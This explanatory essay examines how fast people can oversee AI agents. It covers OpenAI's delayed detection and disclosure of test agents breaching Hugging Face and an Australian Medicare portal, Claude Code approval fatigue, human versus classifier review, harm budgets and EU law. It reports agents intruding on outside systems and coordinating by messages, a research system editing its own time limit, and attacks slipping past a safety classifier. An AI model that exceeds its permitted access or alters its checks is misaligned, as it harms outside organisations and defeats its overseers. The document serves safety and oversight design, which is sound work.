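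The alert of 27 June came about a day after the activity it concerned, and two weeks before the intrusion. Staff could have stopped the test but judged that they didn't need to. The next alert that OpenAI reports came eight days later. Wrongly dismissing an alert can therefore delay a response more than receiving it late, although 27 June would count as a success if judged only by how quickly staff responded. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

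OpenAI has since set time limits for alerts and responses. Its monitors, which check the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

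This changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June the test continued because nobody had judged a stop necessary, whereas now it should pause unless someone can show that the alarm is false. Some harmless tests will therefore be paused too. The limits also don't cover the time before a monitor detects the activity, which was the longest part of the delay in July. An hour is still long enough for an agent working at three steps a minute to take 180 more steps before the pause.

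OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The estimate also covers only the alert, and staff would still have had to reach a different judgement than they did in June.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found a case with a longer delay. In June, one of its internal models had gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

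Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents that the Australian government later released. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day and started validating it on 14 September, after a weekend. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the incident nine days after the email.

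The usual figure of 84 days, given in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the first access to OpenAI noticing | 8 days | up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI noticing to telling the organisation | 1 day | at least 29 days |
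| From the message to the organisation reading it | same day | 1.5 days |

A developer has to detect what its agent has done before it can stop the agent or prevent a repeat. The affected organisation may not know that it has files to check and a weakness to repair until the developer discloses the incident. OpenAI could have shortened the 29 days by disclosing sooner, without improving its monitoring.

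Disclosure also takes time, because someone has to notice a warning, judge it and act on it. The minister responsible for the public service told reporters that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, so a genuine warning had to wait until someone opened and then verified it. OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect other organisations on what it calls a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware attributes this to security reasons. Telling the public later can protect an organisation while it repairs a weakness, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the organisation itself. OpenAI has apologised for its response, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

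The detection date is public in both of OpenAI's cases. A disclosure date alone is less informative. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure, but these dates don't show how long Anthropic took to notice the problem or how long it then spent investigating.

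### How people watch a coding agent

These incidents happened in tests that ran without a person watching each agent. Ordinary users are often present while an agent works, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures on how they supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The study measures the length of each *turn*, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

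The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline came partly from the user base doubling between January and mid-February, and partly from people returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

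The increase stayed smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic thinks users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious tasks. Turn length measures lead only roughly, because a user may check steps during the turn or may not look at the result when it ends.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rises to over 40 per cent by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

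Anthropic thinks people learn where approval is unnecessary, then switch to watching the agent and intervening when needed. Data from its own staff are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, a person who checks it less may be using their time well.

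The same figures would appear if people were paying less attention. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts may turn them off, then interrupt only when the agent is visibly stuck. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or a correction in only about 3 per cent of turns.

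The rise from 5 to 9 per cent is also hard to interpret because a user who interrupts equally often per minute will interrupt a larger share of long turns than of short ones. The experienced users may have differed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that some of the change in approvals may reflect users adjusting a default setting that requires manual approval of every action.

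Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls from other companies' agents that use its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls at that rate will take several irreversible actions.

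The agent can also get a person's attention by asking a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking shortens the delay because the person doesn't have to notice the problem first. It works only when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

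Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people now give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable. A model that fails half the time on such tasks also still needs someone to find the failures. Zhu and Cai, who reviewed research up to August 2026, are more cautious. They find stronger evidence that agents can do more kinds of things than evidence that anyone can verify the results or recover from failures.

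### Approval by habit

A user who must approve each command before it runs gives a verdict within seconds, and the agent never gets more than one step ahead of the user. If the user doesn't read the command, the verdict adds only a short delay. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It adds that some users switch the prompts off, which it describes as unsafe in most situations.

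The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an Anthropic figure that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97 per cent and suggested that manual review "can become habitual". A high approval rate alone doesn't establish that review has become habitual, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were safe.

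A better test is to show people commands known to be dangerous. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic did this, and human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent). Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A *classifier*, an automated checker that labels commands as safe or dangerous, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall during the session.

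If one command in a hundred is dangerous and the reviewer approves all the safe ones, the chance that an approved command is dangerous depends on the share of dangerous commands the reviewer catches.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 1.00% |
| Person after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.95% |
| Average person in the test | 13.6% | 0.87% |
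| Classifier | 89% | 0.11% |

An approval from the average tester therefore barely changes the risk. In the lamp example, a perfect verdict was worth $6 before the cost of delay. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of false claims and blocks no honest ones would be worth 82 cents. An organisation that records only the number of approvals would not see this difference in value.

Anthropic published the results to support making automated review the default for many of its customers, so independent tests would be valuable. Dangerous commands planted in a test may also be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, as Zhao and colleagues found with planted calculation errors. A developer choosing a classifier also needs to know how many safe commands it blocks, because one that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is large, and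 the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

The decline also makes it harder to choose how often to check. The checkpoint law assumes that the hundredth check is as good as the first. If each extra prompt makes the reviewer less attentive, checking every step may catch fewer errors than checking less often, even before counting the reviewer's time.

Developers seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but developers also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design, so the two rates don't measure attention alone.

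### Seeing too little

Even a careful reviewer can make a poorly informed decision if the request leaves out important information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes what a supervisor would have to follow, including the agent's reasoning, plan, choice of tools, inputs to those tools and exchanges with other programs. This material is long, appears quickly and is scattered across parts of the system, some of which change or disappear. An agent's stated reasoning may also differ from what led to its action.

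People cope by checking a plan or test results instead of every step. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Either shortcut can fail. Someone who approves a plan to "refund the damaged item" can't tell from the plan that the agent will pick the wrong item, so people who reject 39 per cent of plans have not necessarily checked the steps.

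Passi and Singh give an example from 2024, when the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating scientific research. Some experiments ran past the time limit the researchers had set. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Someone who saw only a finished experiment would have had no reason to suspect this. Researchers in the biology laboratory similarly found that an agent could appear to have completed a task until closer review revealed a shortcut or misaligned data.

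Giving the reviewer everything creates the opposite problem of too much to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If three specialists can't read the full record of one incident afterwards, a user is unlikely to follow a similar amount of material while the agents are still running.

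### Being unable to judge

Passi and Singh argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer knows enough about what the system can and can't do, can see enough of its actions, has meaningful control over it, and can intervene in time. A pause button meets only part of this requirement, since the user also has to know when to press it. Zhu and Cai likewise warn that having a takeover button available doesn't prove that control is effective.

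On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had a pause button and had seen some of the activity in time, but they did not understand what it meant, and a faster alarm would not have helped them understand it. Even after the alert of 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not recognise the significance of the messages agents were passing to one another.

Using agents may weaken people's ability to judge them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* builds on what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. She argued that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. The paper cites studies of AI users that found lost skills, reduced vigilance and excessive trust. It adds that new workers may never acquire the skills, and that experts also rely too heavily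 on AI when they work slightly outside their field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

The position paper draws together other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation or on chatbots. Some of this evidence is only indirectly relevant. For instance, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't measure how well they would supervise an agent. The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger because Anthropic's test measured reviewers' decisions directly. The evidence that months of using agents make people worse at overseeing them is less direct.

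Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. If the shop's agent makes one mistake in a thousand refunds, its reviewer may approve refunds for weeks without seeing a mistake. The shop still makes fewer wrong refunds, but it can't assume the reviewer will catch them.

Both papers recommend building in points where a person has to stop and think about a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Reviewer fatigue can also affect later models, because developers commonly train them on human feedback. If a tired reviewer approves the wrong delivery refunds and the developer uses those approvals as examples of good work, the next version of the agent may learn to make the same mistake.

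## Setting the permitted lead

Oversight signals can be slow, and quick ones may carry little information, so whoever runs an agent has to decide how far it may go without a useful one. Road law deals with a similar problem. A driver at night can't see whether the road beyond the headlights is clear, but doesn't have to wait for daylight. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, and German traffic law has much the same rule.

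A car at speed $v$ travels $vt$ metres during the driver's reaction time $t$, then another $v^2/2a$ metres while it brakes at a rate $a$. If the driver can see $d$ metres of clear road, the rule requires

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

If a driver can see 50 metres ahead, brakes at 5 m/s² and takes one second to react, the limit is 17.9 metres a second, or about 64 km/h. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the limit falls to 14.5 metres a second, or 52 km/h, on the same road with the same brakes.

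An agent's oversight delay corresponds to a driver's reaction time. Braking adds little, because software can usually halt an agent soon after someone decides to stop it. The closest equivalent to the clear road ahead is the amount of unverified work that the agent's owner could undo or accept losing. The match is inexact because nobody has checked the steps that the agent hasn't taken yet.

On roads so narrow that oncoming traffic would be in danger, German law requires drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see, because an oncoming driver may need the other half. In the one-second example, this stricter rule lowers the limit to 11.6 metres a second. An agent that shares records with staff or other agents needs a similar margin, since someone else may change the records while it works.

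### A safe stop in reserve

A drone in a forest can see only a short way past each tree, so the road rule would keep it very slow. In 2019, Jesus Tordesillas and colleagues at MIT published a flight planner that lets a drone fly faster and still be able to stop safely. In each round, it plans a fast path that may enter space the sensors haven't covered, and a second path that leaves the first one early and stops inside space the sensors have confirmed is clear. The drone flies only the stretch before the two paths divide. If the next round finds a new safe stop further on, the drone keeps going. Otherwise, it follows the second path it already has and stops.

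The drone can therefore plan far beyond what it has verified, but it can't fly far beyond it. An agent can work the same way if it always has a *verified fallback*, a safe state that someone has checked in advance and that the system can still reach. When the shop's agent reprices the catalogue for a sale, it can draft all the new prices at once, then publish them 20 at a time. A separate program restores the old prices after ten minutes unless a reviewer has confirmed the new ones. The shop may have to honour some orders at a wrong price, but only on 20 products and for at most ten minutes.

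Halting is sometimes unsafe. If the agent stops after removing 50 kettles from one warehouse's records but before adding them to another's, the kettles disappear from the books. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a rollback requires a clearly defined safe state, which may not exist once an agent has taken an irreversible action. An emergency stop requires someone to anticipate the events that should trigger it. Both requirements are reasons to establish the fallback before the agent acts.

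### How much can go wrong before anyone stops it

The harm an agent can do before oversight takes effect is its *exposure*. If the agent takes $r$ actions an hour, a share $p$ of them are wrong, each wrong one costs $\ell$, and the oversight delay is $D$ hours, the expected loss is

$$E = r \times p \times \ell \times D.$$

Suppose the shop's agent issues 120 refunds an hour, 1 per cent are wrong, each wrong one loses $50, and a fault takes half an hour to catch. The expected loss in that time is 120 × 0.01 × $50 × 0.5 = $30. But if the agent has misread the refund policy, every refund could be wrong, and the shop would lose 60 × $50 = $3,000 before anyone intervenes.

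The average loss can hide this difference. If the agent makes independent mistakes in 1 per cent of refunds, the expected loss over half an hour is $30, and the chance of losing more than $150 is about 0.3 per cent. If it instead has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the policy and getting all 60 refunds wrong, the expected loss is still $30, but the shop loses $3,000 once in every hundred half-hours. An agent applies the same instructions with the same model each time, so its mistakes are likely to be *correlated* in this way. The limit should therefore be based on the loss if one fault affects everything the agent does, with $p$ set to 1.

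| Refunds an hour | Loss per wrong refund | Oversight delay | Expected loss at 1% wrong | Loss if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $50 | 30 minutes | $30 | $3,000 |
| 1,200 | $50 | 30 minutes | $300 | $30,000 |
| 1,200 | $50 | 3 minutes | $30 | $3,000 |
| 1,200 | $5 | 30 minutes | $30 | $3,000 |
| 120 | $50 | 8 days | $11,520 | $1,152,000 |

An agent that issues refunds ten times as fast needs an oversight delay a tenth as long, or a tenth of the loss per refund, to keep the same exposure. Exposure depends on how often the agent takes actions that can do harm, so a model that thinks ten times as fast adds no exposure if only 120 customers an hour want refunds. Ten copies of the agent, each issuing 120 refunds an hour, have the same exposure as a single agent ten times as fast, because they would all misread the policy in the same way.

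The last row uses the eight days that OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. A shop that sets its limit by the half-hour in which it hopes to catch a fault will badly underestimate its possible loss if the alarm fails. It can avoid relying on that estimate by having the software stop the agent after 60 unchecked refunds. It can then lose at most $3,000, however long the reviewer takes. The value-of-waiting rule and the checkpoint law do not cap the loss, because both minimise an average cost.

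### Ways to set the limit

The simplest method is to sort actions by how hard they are to undo. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for running scientific computing jobs, agents may by default read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, since doing so could change their own permissions. They also need approval to submit a set of jobs, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the user authorises a research agent for every class of risk, none of them, or a chosen list. Even with every class authorised, the agent has to wait for a person when it reaches a high-risk confirmation or needs a new permission.

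An action's label may be a poor guide to its effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mouse click is a minor operation unless it confirms the deletion of a database. *AI Agents Under EU Law* would therefore set the level of oversight for each action, based partly on the circumstances at the time. If an agent requests a credit score, a person should check a result near the cut-off more carefully than a clear pass, even though the agent made the same call in both cases.

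Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a rule from the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, that an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting people. A shop agent that reads an email, looks up a customer's address and sends a reply does all three. Each step is routine, but an instruction hidden in the email could make the agent send the address to a stranger.

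A *harm budget* limits the total possible loss instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simple spending limit in its rule for when an agent should escalate a decision to a person:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \ \text{ or the action is irreversible, or } \ \text{cost} > B.$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, $\tau$ is a confidence threshold and $B$ is the amount the agent may spend by itself. If $B$ is $100 and applies to each action separately, it stops none of the sixty wrong $50 refunds. A harm budget should be a running total of what the agent could have lost since the last check, and only a check should reduce it.

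Someone has to put a price on the harm, which is easy for a refund but hard for a leaked address. If the developer enters zero because there is no obvious figure, the agent can keep leaking addresses without using any of its budget.

The threshold $\tau$ in the same rule relies on the agent's confidence, which helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure about something unfamiliar, but not when it is confidently wrong. It is therefore reasonable to shorten an agent's lead when its confidence is low, but high confidence is a poor reason to extend it. An agent's requests for help may also have little to do with danger. When Anthropic looked at why Claude Code stopped to consult its users, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

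The remaining method is to let an agent earn a longer lead through its track record. If an agent has issued 3,000 refunds and all were right, its error rate on similar refunds is probably below 0.1 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). But an excellent overall record may come almost entirely from easy cases. If one refund in 500 involves the harder question of customs duty, the record contains only about six of these, and six successes can't rule out an error rate as high as 39 per cent.

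An agent's record in one place may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small vending business that Anthropic had Claude run. Claude lost money at first, then did much better in Anthropic's offices with newer models and better oversight tools. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same improved system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An agent can also change without moving, for example as it builds up a memory of past sessions, so its old record may no longer describe it. To detect such changes, *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends saving versions of an agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with that of the assessed version.

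Four possible faults at the shop show where each method works:

| Fault | Class of action | Harm budget | Confidence | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty wrong $50 refunds | misses it if small refunds are allowed | stops it at the limit | misses it | misses it |
| A customer's address sent to a stranger | stops it if outside messages need approval | misses it unless someone has priced it | probably misses it | misses it |
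| A $40 refund with unfamiliar customs duty | misses it | misses it | stops it if the agent is unsure | stops it if each type of case has its own record |
| A $20,000 payment to the wrong supplier | stops it | stops it | misses it if the agent is sure | misses it |

No single method covers every row of the table, so it makes sense to combine them and apply whichever limit is tightest at the time. A running harm budget should come first because it is the only one of the four that limits the harm from a fault nobody has thought of, provided that someone has put a value on that harm. Each additional trigger produces more requests for approval, which is a drawback if people stop reading them.

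### Who should set it

An agent's limit has to be in software that the agent can't alter, because telling the agent to respect it is not enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that a model rewarded in training for evading oversight may do so even when its instructions clearly forbid it.

Users also have reasons to loosen limits. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point switched to a mode that bypasses permission checks, or had told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution, in which users and projects have their own settings but the organisation sets cost ceilings and data rules that a project can't override. A programmer could then let an agent edit files freely but couldn't let it publish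 the company's code.

The organisation may in turn set too generous a limit when someone else bears the loss. The shop can decide whether to risk $3,000 of its own money. It has less reason to be careful with a customer's privacy, and a company that uses an agent to reject job applicants may never hear from the people it wrongly turned away. Customers and applicants don't set the limit, so their protection depends mainly on the law.

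### What the law and expert guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the system's provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk. The shop's refund agent generally isn't, so Article 14 wouldn't set its limit even after those dates.

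The Act doesn't set a maximum delay or number of steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* derives a requirement from the risk assessment that providers must carry out. If an action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and the system needs a way for a person to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions. The Act doesn't require prior approval if the remaining risk is acceptable without it. This is the paper's interpretation, written in April 2026, before the postponement and before the technical standards for Article 14 were final.

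Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 will work for agents. They say it is naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The provider must build oversight measures or specify them for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend the system if serious risks arise. But they find that the Act doesn't clearly require the organisation to put complex oversight measures into practice, although it is closest to what the agent does.

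The experts whom Singapore convened in May 2026, from AI companies, government institutes and universities, start from the premise that people can't approve every action in a long task. They recommend human decisions at defined points, matched to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations can then relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, instead of granting that autonomy from the start. The experts also want whoever controls the agent's environment to be responsible for both stopping the agent and reversing its effects. They give no figures for how reliable an agent must be or how much extra autonomy it should gain. An organisation that follows the recommendations should keep separate records for rare and dangerous cases, because otherwise an agent will gain autonomy based on its performance in easy cases.

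### Holding only what depends on the verdict

Waiting for approval delays less work if the agent holds only the actions that depend on the one under review, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes. To do this, the software has to trace which planned actions need that action's result. While the $40 kettle refund is under review, the agent can't tell the customer that the money is on its way, close the ticket or add the refund to the month's total, but it can still reorder kettles.

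*AutoSwarm* (2026) coordinates groups of agents. When an agent needs to wait for an answer, the system records the original request, who should answer it, and how the agent should continue afterwards. Before the wait starts, the system checks that the other party can answer without first needing the agent's finished work, since otherwise both would wait forever. If no answer comes in time, the system sends the question to the agent's superior and never treats silence as approval.

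The situation may change while a request waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete request and later resumes from that point, so a reviewer who approves $40 can be sure that the agent won't issue $400. But if a colleague has refunded the kettle by phone in the meantime, carrying out the saved request pays the customer twice. In *Faramesh* (2026), the system treats approval as one more fact about the current state, then evaluates the action again against its rules and that state, so approval alone doesn't authorise the action. A shop would need both methods, because the saved request keeps the amount from changing and the second evaluation can catch the duplicate payment if the colleague's refund is in the records.

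Letting agents work while they wait also changes how often they should ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that doesn't know a product's lead time. If it has nothing else to do, it should first search earlier orders and ask the manager only if the search fails. If it still has to calculate delivery costs, it should ask immediately and do the calculation while it waits. The agent wastes less time in the second case, but the manager has more questions to answer. If the search works 80 per cent of the time and the manager is available half the time, the manager answers 10 per cent of questions in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

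Dependency tracking has a more serious limitation when errors are correlated. If the kettle refund is wrong because the agent misread the policy, the next customer's refund is probably wrong too. The second refund doesn't use any data from the first, so the software would let it go ahead. The shop could treat all refunds under the same policy as dependent on one another, and hold the rest once a reviewer rejects one. It would still need the cap on unverified refunds, because the agent's lead keeps growing while it works on other things.

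### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require a person to approve every action. Part of the case is that reviewers have limited time. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each refund can check at most 120 an hour, so an agent that issues 1,200 an hour needs ten reviewers. The case also rests on approval fatigue and on the test in which Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

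That test also suggests how much a human approver adds to the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would therefore have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. They caught six, so people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

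Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

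There is still a good case for requiring approval before some actions. Approval is the only kind of human oversight that can prevent the first wrong transfer, and for some transfers even one mistake is too costly. A reviewer may also know something that no software does, such as that the customer called that morning to cancel. An automated check built on a similar model may share the agent's misunderstanding. The check also has to withstand people trying to get past it. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the classifier missed 7 per cent of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate for ordinary use. But if each miss were independent, an attacker who made twenty such attempts would have about a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Partly for this reason, repeated blocks should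 bring in a person, as they do in Claude Code, which returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Human approval of an action can also serve mainly to give the organisation someone to blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. A reviewer who gets 120 requests an hour is in that position.

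For routine commands, the evidence favours Anthropic's view, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The evidence doesn't justify removing the approval requirement for rare actions that could do severe and permanent harm, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Requiring approval for such actions need not take much time, since Anthropic estimates that fewer than one in a hundred actions by its customers' agents are irreversible.

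But fewer requests alone won't make people careful. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Each request also has to help the reviewer find the problem. In *Research-Native by Construction*, each question to a person describes the available choices and gives the agent's recommendation and the facts behind it. For a refund, those facts could include the customer's words, so a reviewer can see "only for the kettle" next to a proposed payment of $100. The recommendation may make people more likely to agree, so a developer should test whether reviewers catch more errors with or without it.

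### The same rule for a training run

Training can also get ahead of oversight, because a developer may add new abilities to a model before anyone has tested its existing ones. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It restarted the run on 28 August. In September, OpenAI said that safety cases should come before continued frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

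This is the stopping-distance rule applied to a developer. The developer may continue only as far as it can show that it would notice a danger and stop in time. This is harder to apply than the rule for a refund agent because training changes the system that the safety case describes. Suppose a developer tests the model once a week and needs two days to judge the results. When each verdict arrives, the model has trained for up to nine days since the last test it is known to have passed. The safety case has to cover whatever the model could become in those nine days.

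Developers can easily undo training by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, but they can't undo what the model did to other people's systems in the meantime, which is how the July intrusion caused harm. A safety case for further training therefore has to show that the model can't reach those systems during training and testing. Someone other than the company that wants to continue has to judge the case, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't set its own limit.
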